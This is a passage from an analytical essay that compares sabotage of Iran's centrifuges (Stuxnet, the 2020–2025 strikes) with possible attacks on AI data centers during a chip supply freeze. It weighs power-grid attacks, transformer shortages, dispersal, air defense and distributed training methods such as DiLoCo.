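Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to, because Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. A slow rise in breakages was easier to mistake for bad parts or poor assembly, since IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway.

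IAEA inspectors counted the machines at Natanz every few months. One hall, module A26, had space for 18 cascades, of which 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. From these counts, Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges, or 11 to 12 percent of the 8,692 it had installed by November. On that estimate, the attack destroyed slightly more machines than normally break in a year.

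Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed at the higher level afterward. The plant itself was slower to recover. Six of module A26's cascades were still idle in August 2010, and the plant needed more gas to produce each kilogram. In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly stopped enriching. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) call the halt mysterious in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*. Damage may have caused it, or Iran may have been cleaning its computers.

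The main analysts disagree about how much effect the sabotage had. Albright and colleagues think the disruption was far more serious than Iran admitted, and that Stuxnet may have succeeded for a time if the aim was limited damage. They don't say that Stuxnet definitely caused the losses. Langner estimates a setback of two years, though he wrote in *Stuxnet’s Secret Twin* (2013) that Stuxnet's effect was unclear because no one knew how many control systems it had infected.

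The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more skeptical. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he wrote that Stuxnet "at best" slowed enrichment for a while. Cato adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she reasons that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have noticed and encouraged it to improve security.

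Much of the disagreement is about what Iran would have produced without the attack. Rising output doesn't prove that the attack failed, since output might have risen faster without it. But a rough calculation suggests that the broken machines alone cannot explain a two-year delay. Suppose Iran would otherwise have had 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, but the attack put 1,000 of them out of use for six months. Iran would have lost a fifth of its output over that time, or about 1.2 months' production. Even if replacing the machines took a full year, the loss would be about 2.4 months' production.

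A two-year setback would have to come mostly from something else, such as engineers delaying expansion while they searched for a fault they could not explain. Langner thinks causing this frustration was part of the purpose, and he may be right, but the inspectors' counts cannot measure it. The counts fit Lindsay's view better. Barzashka's suggestion that Iran benefited overall is harder to accept, because attackers got through again in 2020 and 2021 despite any security improvements Iran had made.

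### From machines to workshops

Iran removed far more centrifuges under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers than it had lost to Stuxnet, cutting its installed machines from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also let inspectors monitor the workshops that made rotors. But most of the removed machines went into storage, and after the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began expanding its enrichment program again. Its newer models each did several times the work of an IR-1.

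On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked much of the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage and said it would slow production. No reliable count of the lost centrifuges exists, and one would capture little of the damage, because the main loss was centrifuges that Iran could no longer build on schedule. Iran responded by announcing a new assembly hall inside a mountain near Natanz.

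The next attack was on machines already in use. In April 2021, Natanz suddenly lost both its main and backup power. In Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright explains that a centrifuge has to slow down gradually because the vibration of an abrupt stop can break it. An Iranian lawmaker said that thousands had been damaged or destroyed, but no inspector's count confirms this. The attack may have deprived Iran of months of output, but within a week Iran had used it as the occasion to start enriching some uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and a step much closer to a bomb.

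In June 2021 a drone attack damaged the workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran made rotor parts. It also damaged some of the IAEA's cameras, and Iran kept inspectors from replacing them for months. Iran restarted production and later moved the work to other sites, including an underground one at Natanz. By then the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, and outsiders had lost more knowledge of the program than after any earlier attack.

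The attacks of July 2020 and June 2021 follow the same logic that makes chip fabs better targets than clusters while chips are still being delivered. Suppose a hypothetical program makes 300 centrifuges a month. It could replace 1,000 destroyed machines in a little over three months, but closing its only workshop for six months would prevent it from making 1,800. The attackers never explained their choice of targets, and the blackout between the two attacks shows that they were still targeting installed machines. Langner notes that Iran had received tampered equipment before Stuxnet, so they had also been interfering with its supplies for years.

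Attacks on the workshops that made centrifuge rotors also only delayed Iran. A rotor workshop needs skilled staff and some specialized machine tools, and Iran could install the tools elsewhere within months. By June 2025 it had nearly 22,000 centrifuges, two and a half times as many as at the 2009 peak, and many were better models.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined on June 21. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), which cites the Institute for Science and International Security. The figure presumably comes from counts made before the strikes, because Iran has not let inspectors examine the wreckage.

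The attackers also hit centrifuge production. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* lists the Karaj manufacturing site as damaged and concludes that the attacks effectively destroyed the enrichment program. Within two weeks, Iran had for the first time lost both most of its centrifuges and much of its ability to replace them.

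Estimates of the delay still ranged from months to many years. An early, low-confidence Pentagon assessment put it at months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* contrasts that with the view of arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

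These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges could take many years, but building one bomb from uranium that is already highly enriched requires only a small part of it. Acton and Lewis based their estimates on surviving centrifuges, some new ones, an undeclared site and the existing uranium.

Evidence from the next year and a half supports the Israeli view of the large plants. In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found little significant activity at the three main sites. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, they did little new damage to the enrichment plants because the plants were already in ruins. The Jerusalem Post reports that the attacks concentrated on sites for turning enriched uranium into a weapon. The strikes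 also killed people central to the program, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

The evidence about what Iran still has is more worrying for the attackers. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in the fall of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). If so, the centrifuges were probably spares that had never been in the bombed halls. Satellite images showed more construction at the mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year (Bermudez, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026).

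In February 2026 the IAEA estimated that the Isfahan site held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) says that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a crew could move without heavy equipment.

Inspectors cannot settle these questions. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

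### Would the damage have lasted if Iran could not build replacements?

If Iran had been unable to make more centrifuges after Stuxnet, its loss of 1,000 machines would have been permanent, as in the argument about frozen supply. But if Langner's figures are right and Iran's idle centrifuges worked, it could have replaced the lost machines with idle ones and kept enriching as before. Its maximum would have fallen from 9,000 machines to 8,000, leaving it less room to expand.

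Without that reserve, the loss would have mattered more. A plant cut from 5,000 machines to 4,000 needs 30 months for work that would have taken 24. That delay is useful to an attacker but hardly decisive, and normal breakage of 10 percent a year would remove as many machines in a little over two years. A supply freeze prolongs the effect of a small attack because the lost machines can't be replaced, but it doesn't increase the number lost in the attack.

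AI companies have few spare accelerators, so losing some during a freeze would immediately reduce how much computing they could do. A company that expected a freeze and an attack might therefore want to keep some chips in storage, but it would give up computing power that a less cautious rival would use.

The strikes of June 2025 come closer to testing whether losses last when the victim cannot replace them, because they destroyed both centrifuges and the workshops that made them. Iran's known enrichment plants were still out of action in November 2026, but this is only weak evidence that such losses last. Further attacks and the threat of more may also have kept Iran from rebuilding in the open, and outsiders cannot tell how much it has rebuilt underground.

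### How far the comparison with AI clusters holds

Destroying centrifuges or AI chips doesn't destroy what they have already produced. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is a little like a trained model, since most of the work is done and the result is small enough to hide. But uranium gets used up and can't be copied, unlike a model's weights. Iran has enough for perhaps ten bombs and would need working centrifuges to enrich more.

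On the other hand, clusters are better targets than centrifuges in one respect, because attacking them can have some effect even after a model has been trained. The model still needs accelerators to run, whereas if Iran had already built a bomb, destroying every centrifuge it owned would have left the bomb as powerful as before.

AI clusters are much worse targets than Iran's centrifuges were because they involve more machines and more owners. Iran had more than thirty nuclear facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*, but nearly all of its known centrifuges were at three of them, and those centrifuges served one program. After a strike, the United States could requisition commercial accelerators from businesses such as banks and online shops, but Iran had no commercial centrifuges to requisition.

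Centrifuges are easier to replace than advanced chips. Iran repeatedly rebuilt its centrifuge workshops and could put them under a mountain. Chip fabs take far longer to replace, so a state that lost accelerators during a supply freeze could not quietly recover as Iran did after 2010 and 2021. Its losses would therefore probably last longer than Iran's did, at least if that state were the United States. China would be somewhat closer to Iran's position because it can make its own chips in small numbers.

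The balance of power is probably the most important difference. Lindsay concludes that cyberattacks can slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they are most attractive when deterrence makes open attack look too dangerous. For years Israel and the United States could choose between sabotage and bombing. After sabotage failed to stop Iran, they bombed it, and bombed it again eight months later. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter them.

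Two nuclear powers would have much more reason to limit themselves to covert sabotage, the kind of attack that achieved least in Iran. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden cannot do much more damage than the victim expects from ordinary failures. If a hidden attack doubled a state's normal loss of accelerators from 5 to 10 percent a year, it would take more than six years for the state to have 30 percent fewer accelerators than it would otherwise have had.

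A saboteur willing to be discovered could do more damage, but would then have to consider retaliation. Accelerators also lack the centrifuge's fragile rotor, and most of their recorded faults disappear after a restart.

Iran's responses suggest that an attack would also make the rival harder to assess. In 2009 outsiders could read the number of working cascades in a quarterly report, but by 2026 they were using satellite pictures to guess how many centrifuges were inside a mountain. At the start of a freeze, two rivals might each be able to estimate the other's accelerators fairly well from sales records and visible construction. After the first attack, the victim would have a strong reason to hide what remained, and the attacker would find it harder to tell whether it had gained anything or needed to strike again.

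## Would cutting a cluster's electricity do as well as destroying its chips?

A state could cut off the electricity to a rival's accelerators instead of destroying them. During a chip freeze, this would usually gain the attacker much less, because the accelerators would still work when the power came back. But large transformers have become so scarce that replacing a destroyed one might take years, and an outage that long would hurt the cluster's owner almost as much as losing the chips.

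### How power reaches a cluster

A transmission line carries electricity to a large AI data center at very high voltage, which reduces the energy lost as heat. At a substation on or near the site, large power transformers lower the voltage, and smaller transformers beside the buildings lower it again for the computers. If the grid fails, batteries keep the machines running for a few minutes while backup generators start. The generators usually burn diesel, and operators tend to store enough for a day or two.

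Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the largest site could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November. Cooling and other equipment add roughly a fifth, for a total of about 1,250 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction should have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

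### Why large transformers are scarce

A transformer is basically two coils of wire around a steel core, but the largest weigh about 400 tons, and manufacturers build them to order. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), gives an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design. A spare from one substation therefore often doesn't fit another. The core needs a special steel with aligned crystals, which reduce energy loss, and only one American mill makes it, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026).

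The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers (Giamo, 2026, *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid*). In April 2026, President Trump declared U.S. capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited" and warned that this left the country vulnerable in a war. His declaration authorizes the Energy Department to buy equipment and finance factories (Federal Register, 2026, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*). A later order restricts foreign grid components. Trabish (2026) reports that the industry supports the order's aim but thinks that banning parts by country of origin threatens investment (*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*).

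Buyers wait far longer for large transformers than they did in 2020, though estimates vary. *Material and equipment unavailability*, from MRO, a body that monitors grid reliability in the middle of North America, puts the wait for a large substation transformer at one to two years before 2020 and more than five years in 2024. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), from NIAC, a council that advised the president on infrastructure, gives two to four years. An industry survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2025 that securing a large unit could take up to four years.

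Average waits are shorter. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner, found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest.

Most of the wait is probably time in a queue. Tuddenham reports that a typical transformer took about six months to arrive four years ago, and building one presumably doesn't take four times as long now. If so, an owner who could jump the queue might get a replacement within a year or so. AI companies can afford to pay for priority, because a transformer costs millions of dollars and a gigawatt cluster costs tens of billions. Yury Dvorkin, who led a Johns Hopkins University study of the shortage, expects manufacturers to serve the highest bidder first. In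 a war, the government could also use the Defense Production Act to move a cluster's order ahead of others.

### Would the shortage last through a chip freeze?

A chip freeze would reduce the demand for transformers, because companies would have less reason to build data centers. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that American supply of power transformers falls 30 percent short of demand. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect a shortfall of almost 15 percent over the next four years if electricity demand grows fast, and none if it grows only modestly. They attribute up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortage to data centers, so without data centers the 15 percent shortfall might be closer to 5 percent.

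A war over Taiwan could instead make transformers scarcer. South Korea supplies many of America's imported transformers, and fighting nearby could interrupt shipping. When the Johns Hopkins researchers modeled a trade disruption that cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70 percent, the transformer shortfall rose to about 25 percent. That estimate includes the data centers' demand, so it probably overstates the shortage if chip supply were frozen.

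Factories are also expanding. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity to open in 2026, with the United States adding the most. A gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt for this purpose, so replacing the main transformers of the largest AI site would take less than 1 percent of the new factories' annual output. Many of these factories will make smaller units, though. Hitachi's new plant in Mississippi will make transformers of up to 160 megavolt-amperes (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). The largest AI site would need at least eight of these to carry its full load.

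Spares could shorten the wait further, but data centers have little access to existing ones. American utilities share spare transformers through two programs, the Edison Electric Institute's Spare Transformer Equipment Program and Grid Assurance. According to Giamo, both mainly serve large utilities and transmission companies and largely leave out industrial customers. Giamo proposes a national reserve, funded by a government loan, that data centers could pay to join. Utility Dive reported that the 2024 advisory council suggested a "virtual reserve", in which the government would guarantee some demand for transformers, much as it supports farm prices, and would sell any it had bought when supply was short.

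Government spending so far is modest. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026) offers up to $50 million for refurbishing and reusing old grid equipment and up to $187 million for projects that replace imported materials and parts with American ones.

### Comparing idle chips with destroyed chips

Suppose an attack comes at the start of a complete three-year freeze, and the owner can't use the cluster until the damaged equipment is repaired or replaced.

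| What happens to the cluster | Months of computing lost |
|---|---|
| Power returns after four days | 0.1 |
| A spare transformer arrives after three months | 3 |
| The owner waits 128 weeks for a new transformer | 29 |
| The attack destroys every accelerator | 36 |

If the owner had to wait as long as the 2025 average, cutting the power would do about four-fifths as much harm as destroying every chip. But the owner would have more than two years to find another solution. If after six months it moved the chips to a site with power, it would lose only a sixth as much as if they had been destroyed.

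While new chips keep arriving, an owner who could replace its accelerators within a year would lose more from a two-year wait for a transformer than from losing the chips. A freeze makes the accelerators the more valuable target, because factories could still build transformers but not chips.

An outage might also damage some equipment, though accelerators are less vulnerable to a sudden stop than the centrifuges at Natanz were. A few servers might fail to restart, and a training run would lose the work done since its last saved copy. Otherwise, the owner would have the same cluster when power returned, with slightly less wear than if it had kept running.

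An attacker would need only one or a few successful attacks to destroy a cluster's chips, but would have to keep cutting its power to keep it idle for the whole freeze. If each repair took four days, that would mean about 270 successful attacks over three years, each giving the victim another chance to identify the attacker or strike back.

Cutting power could still be more useful than destroying chips to a state that wanted a concession, because it can be reversed. The state could offer to stop interfering, and the rival would recover nearly all its compute by agreeing. The rival would have little reason to accept, however, if it could restore power by itself within days. It would also have to believe that the attacker would not cut the power again after getting what it wanted, and Fearon thought states often cannot make that kind of promise credibly.

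A short outage might be enough for MAIM, which is meant to stop a particular bid for dominance. A state that feared a rival was weeks away from a decisive model could interrupt the training run and use the delay to negotiate. The delay would last only as long as the outage, plus the few hours the rival needed to redo lost work, unless the state could interrupt the run again.

### How grids have recovered from attack

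Ukraine's grid shows that power can return quickly after an attack, but that repair crews struggle to keep up with repeated strikes. In December 2015, a cyberattack widely attributed to Russia cut off about 225,000 customers, and the utilities restored their power within hours. Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on the grid in October 2022. In one week around the start of September 2026, crews from the energy company DTEK restored power to more than 900,000 homes (Mukhina, 2026, *Now on the 1,657th day*).

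Ukraine's energy ministry says Russia has carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports that blackouts typically last for hours while crews make repairs, and that most regions have scheduled power cuts. Repairs around Kyiv took four days in mid-November after strikes cut power to more than 203,000 families, according to Mukhina's *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026). Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026) reports that some strikes damaged equipment again before crews had finished fixing it.

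Damaged power plants take much longer to restore than service to homes. Many of the Ukrainian plants that Russia has hit will stay offline until at least next summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). Customers can get power back sooner because the grid can supply them from another plant or by another route, and because rationing spreads the remaining supply.

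Attacks on American substations have been far smaller. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. Operators rerouted power and avoided a widespread blackout, but repairs took 27 days. In December 2022, attacks on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, most of whom waited several days to get it back. In both cases, the attackers struck once and the rest of the grid was working normally, so neither shows how the United States would cope with a campaign like Russia's.

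A large cluster would probably be harder to reconnect than a town. A utility can restore a town street by street, but a cluster needs a gigawatt or more at a single point, and there may be no other route with that much spare capacity. Ukrainian crews have also had years of practice and many donated parts. The four days around Kyiv may therefore be too optimistic for a cluster whose own substation was badly damaged, and 27 days may be closer.

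### What would limit the effect

Some planned clusters won't depend on the public grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to run their own off-grid power plants. Others plan to combine a grid connection with smaller on-site generation, often from natural gas. An attack on power plants inside the campus would look much like an attack on the cluster itself, so the attacker would take similar risks for a smaller and less lasting gain. However, many proposed data centers may never open.

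A second grid connection also helps if it comes from a different substation and can carry the whole load. If it can carry only half, the owner can keep half the accelerators running. The owner could also move urgent work to other sites, displacing less important work there.

Some of the accelerators idled by a power cut could move to data centers built for chips that never arrived. The two largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking should add about 1,470 megawatts of computing equipment to what the largest sites have now, which is more than today's biggest cluster uses. But their owners might stop construction in a freeze, since few companies would pay to finish an empty building.

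China would probably recover from an attack on its clusters' power supply faster than the United States would, because it makes more transformers than any other country. If each side idled 30 percent of the other's compute, but the Chinese clusters returned after three months and the American ones after a year, the United States would lose the same share of its compute for four times as long. The American lead would still recover once the power returned, but it would not if the accelerators had been destroyed.

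Governments would also have to decide which customers got power first. Ukraine imposes scheduled cuts on homes and businesses to save electricity for essential facilities. A cluster doing urgent military work might count as essential, but one used mostly to answer users' questions probably wouldn't. Switching off the largest AI site could free more electricity than San Diego uses, so during a severe shortage a government might do so even if the site's power connection was intact.

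### The harm to civilians

An attack on power equipment that a cluster shares with its neighbors would also cut off homes, hospitals and water pumps. ABC News reported on a Kyiv apartment building that loses heat, gas and water whenever the electricity fails. One older woman there has power for only a few hours a day, and her daughter fears what the cold will do to her mother. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI told ABC News that Russia aims to do cumulative economic damage and destabilize cities. People who lost their heating would suffer in the same way even if the attacking state only wanted to idle a cluster.

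Even an attack that damaged only a cluster's own transformers could affect other people later. If the owner paid extra to replace them quickly, a small utility with less money might wait longer for its next transformer, leaving its customers at greater risk of blackouts. Cutting power could therefore harm more civilians than destroying the accelerators in an isolated data center, even though it may seem milder, and the victim's government might respond just as forcefully.

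## Can clusters be protected by dispersal, hardening or air defense?

Cutting a cluster's power would rarely keep it idle for the whole supply freeze, so an attacker who wanted a lasting gain would have to destroy the accelerators. The owner could make that harder by spreading them across more sites, building stronger sites or shooting down incoming weapons. Dispersal would probably help most, and American compute is already more dispersed than the size of its biggest campuses suggests.

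### How concentrated the accelerators are

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, mostly in the United States, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest account for about 28 percent of that. A site with 1,246 megawatts of equipment now ranks first, ahead of the 1,037-megawatt site that led in November.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the 99 sites' share of the world's AI compute at 46 percent in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in older data centers and in sites under 100 megawatts, which attract less notice.

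The five largest sites are all American and hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has 32 to 36 million in total, as the earlier estimates imply, these sites hold about 14 percent of its stock. Destroying all five would cut the American lead over China from about 7:1 to 6:1.

Compute does not seem to be getting less concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the world's stock now doubles in just under nine. The same page puts a large Huawei data center at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the biggest American site. That would be about 2 percent of China's stock, while the biggest American site holds about 4 percent of the American stock. Although the American site is about fourteen times as large, the result of an exchange of attacks depends on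 each site's share of its country's stock, so the United States may be only somewhat more exposed per strike.

One company's compute can be much more concentrated than a country's. The biggest site now holds almost as much compute as OpenAI had across all its sites at the end of 2025. Stopping a particular training run might take only a few strikes, even though changing the balance of compute between two countries would take dozens.

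Large sites are also easy to find. Epoch AI locates them from commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements, and believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that owners cannot move the sites at short notice, unlike the bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. But satellite images do not show who is using the accelerators, and cloud companies often keep their contracts secret, so an attacker might know where a million accelerators are without knowing which ones are training the model it fears.

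### How dispersal changes the count

If a state keeps its accelerators in ten equal sites and each successful strike destroys one site, five strikes destroy half the stock. If the state spreads the same accelerators over a hundred equal sites, five strikes destroy 5 percent, and the attacker needs fifty to destroy half. The five largest American sites hold about 14 percent of the country's stock, the same share that five sites would hold if the stock were spread equally over 35.

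This assumes that one strike destroys a site of any size. A large campus has several buildings, and one weapon might destroy only one of them. If a site ten times as large took ten times as many hits, dispersal would not increase the number of weapons needed, although the attacker would still have to find and reach ten times as many places. The number of hits needed probably rises with a site's size, but less than proportionally, because the buildings on a campus often share power and cooling.

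Interceptors, the weapons that shoot down drones and missiles, also change the count. Suppose the defender divides *I* interceptors equally among *n* sites, each interceptor stops one weapon, and a site takes *m* hits to destroy. At each site it chooses, the attacker must first use up the *I*/*n* interceptors and then land *m* hits. To destroy a fraction *f* of the sites, it needs

*f*(*I* + *nm*) weapons.

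If each site takes four hits, the attacker needs this many weapons to destroy half the stock:

| Number of equal sites | No interceptors | 1,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 520 |
| 100 | 200 | 700 |

The thousand interceptors increase the number of weapons the attacker needs by 500 in both cases. Half of them never fire, because the attacker chooses which sites to hit. Dispersal multiplies the number of weapons needed by ten when there are no interceptors, but raises it by only about a third when there are a thousand. A defender would do better if each interceptor could cover several sites or if the attacker didn't know which sites had them, and worse if interceptors often missed.

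### Whether air defense is affordable

Interceptors often cost many times as much as the drones they destroy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a drone, the defender in the example spends twenty times as much on interceptors as the attacker spends on the extra drones. Drones can also outnumber interceptors. In the magazine's illustration, a country that makes 1,000 interceptors a month, each with a 95 percent chance of success, can stop about 950 drones. If its enemy launches 5,000 that month, more than 4,000 get through.

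But an accelerator is worth far more than a drone. By Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the biggest site cost about $47 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defense for a typical American military base would cost about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year. Small Wars Journal's *CBO* (2026) reports that defending a hundred bases would cost as much as $7.4 billion up front and $500 million a year. If a data center cost about as much to defend as a base, protecting all 99 tracked sites would add a little over 1 percent to the roughly $600 billion they cost. A freeze would strengthen the case for defense, since no amount of money could replace the accelerators.

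These figures cover only small drones. Larger drones and missiles need more expensive defenses, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. The United States and China are too far apart for most cheap drones launched from one to reach the other, but the weapons that could cross that distance include some of the hardest to stop.

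Distance also gives both countries some protection, because attacking the other's home territory would be extremely aggressive. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* makes this point but warns that defense planning would have to change if much of the economy came to depend on a few dozen very large campuses.

Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that data centers have guards and fences but little protection from the air. Their owners are mostly private companies that have never run air defenses. Alexey Lukatsky of the Russian security company Positive Technologies told Vesti.ru's *ЦОДы под прицелом* that Russia had until recently barred private companies from buying such systems, and that they still have no specialists to operate them. Armed forces have specialists but may have no interceptors to spare. A Center for a New American Security study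 cited by Inside Unmanned Systems found that the United States lacks large reserves of affordable interceptors. In a war, data centers would have to compete with bases and cities for them.

### What it costs to split a cluster

Inference is easy to split between sites. Each copy of a model runs on its own small group of accelerators, so a company can put copies in a hundred buildings and send each user's request to any of them. Distance adds some milliseconds of delay, which matters little for a task that takes seconds or hours. Much research is also easy to split, including running small experiments and generating synthetic training data.

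Training one large model is harder to split. In the usual method, called data parallelism, several groups of accelerators hold identical copies of the model. Each group processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then exchange and average their results, update their copies and start the next batch. They may do this more than a million times in one run, and each time the fast groups have to wait for the slow ones.

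Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) calculates how much distance between sites would slow training. It models 23 sites with a combined 10 gigawatts, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and training a model with 72 trillion weights. Each batch takes about five seconds to process. A signal can travel the length of the fiber in 24 milliseconds, but the sites would exchange so much data that each link would need thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. With that capacity, each exchange would take just under a quarter of a second, adding at most five days to a 100-day run.

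The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. A state could therefore disperse its training without losing much speed if it built the network in advance. Building it during a freeze might be harder, because network switches also contain advanced chips. An attacker could also damage the links, though broken fiber is much easier to replace than a broken accelerator.

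Companies already train models across multiple sites. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although it's unclear how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

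Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. A single campus is simpler to engineer, requires fewer permits, and can run any future training method that needs faster communication. In peacetime, then, companies disperse mostly to find electricity, and any protection from attack is a side effect.

### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to train across distant sites without such a large network. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind introduced. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others. It then reports how far its weights have moved. With *M* groups, the average movement is

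Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>*m*</sub>),

where θ<sub>old</sub> stands for the weights they all started from and θ<sub>*m*</sub> for the weights group *m* has reached. A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared model, and every group continues from there. The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so they send about *H* times less data.

The original method still required all the groups to synchronize at the same moment, so one slow or broken group could delay the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tries to fix this by letting the groups agree only approximately. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each group work at its own pace. A central program collects whatever updates are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and leaves out any group that has stopped.

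In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training in eight groups spent 88 percent of the available computing time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27 percent if it could not. A model with five billion weights, trained in eight groups under these simulated failures, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for one trained in the ordinary way without failures.

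Unlike a random fault, a strike can permanently remove a whole group, but in principle the method can handle that too. With eight equal groups at eight sites, losing one site would leave the other seven training at seven-eighths of the original speed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training continued in tests after entire groups dropped out.

Google has also used the method over real distances. Douillard describes training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. The training finished more than twenty times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. It can also combine old and new generations of chips in the same run, which would be useful in a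 freeze.

The main doubt is whether these methods work for the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as Google's 12-billion-weight model. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models with more than 100 billion weights, which is still far fewer than the largest models have. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow.

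Another doubt is whether models trained with DiLoCo do as well after later stages of training, which *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) described as little explored. Douillard, Rush and colleagues have since found no harm. But no one seems to have published a test on a model near the frontier, so a state that had to rely on DiLoCo in a war would be taking some risk with its largest training runs. Most of a leading company's work could move to separate sites without DiLoCo, however, because final runs use only a small part of its compute.

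### Building underground

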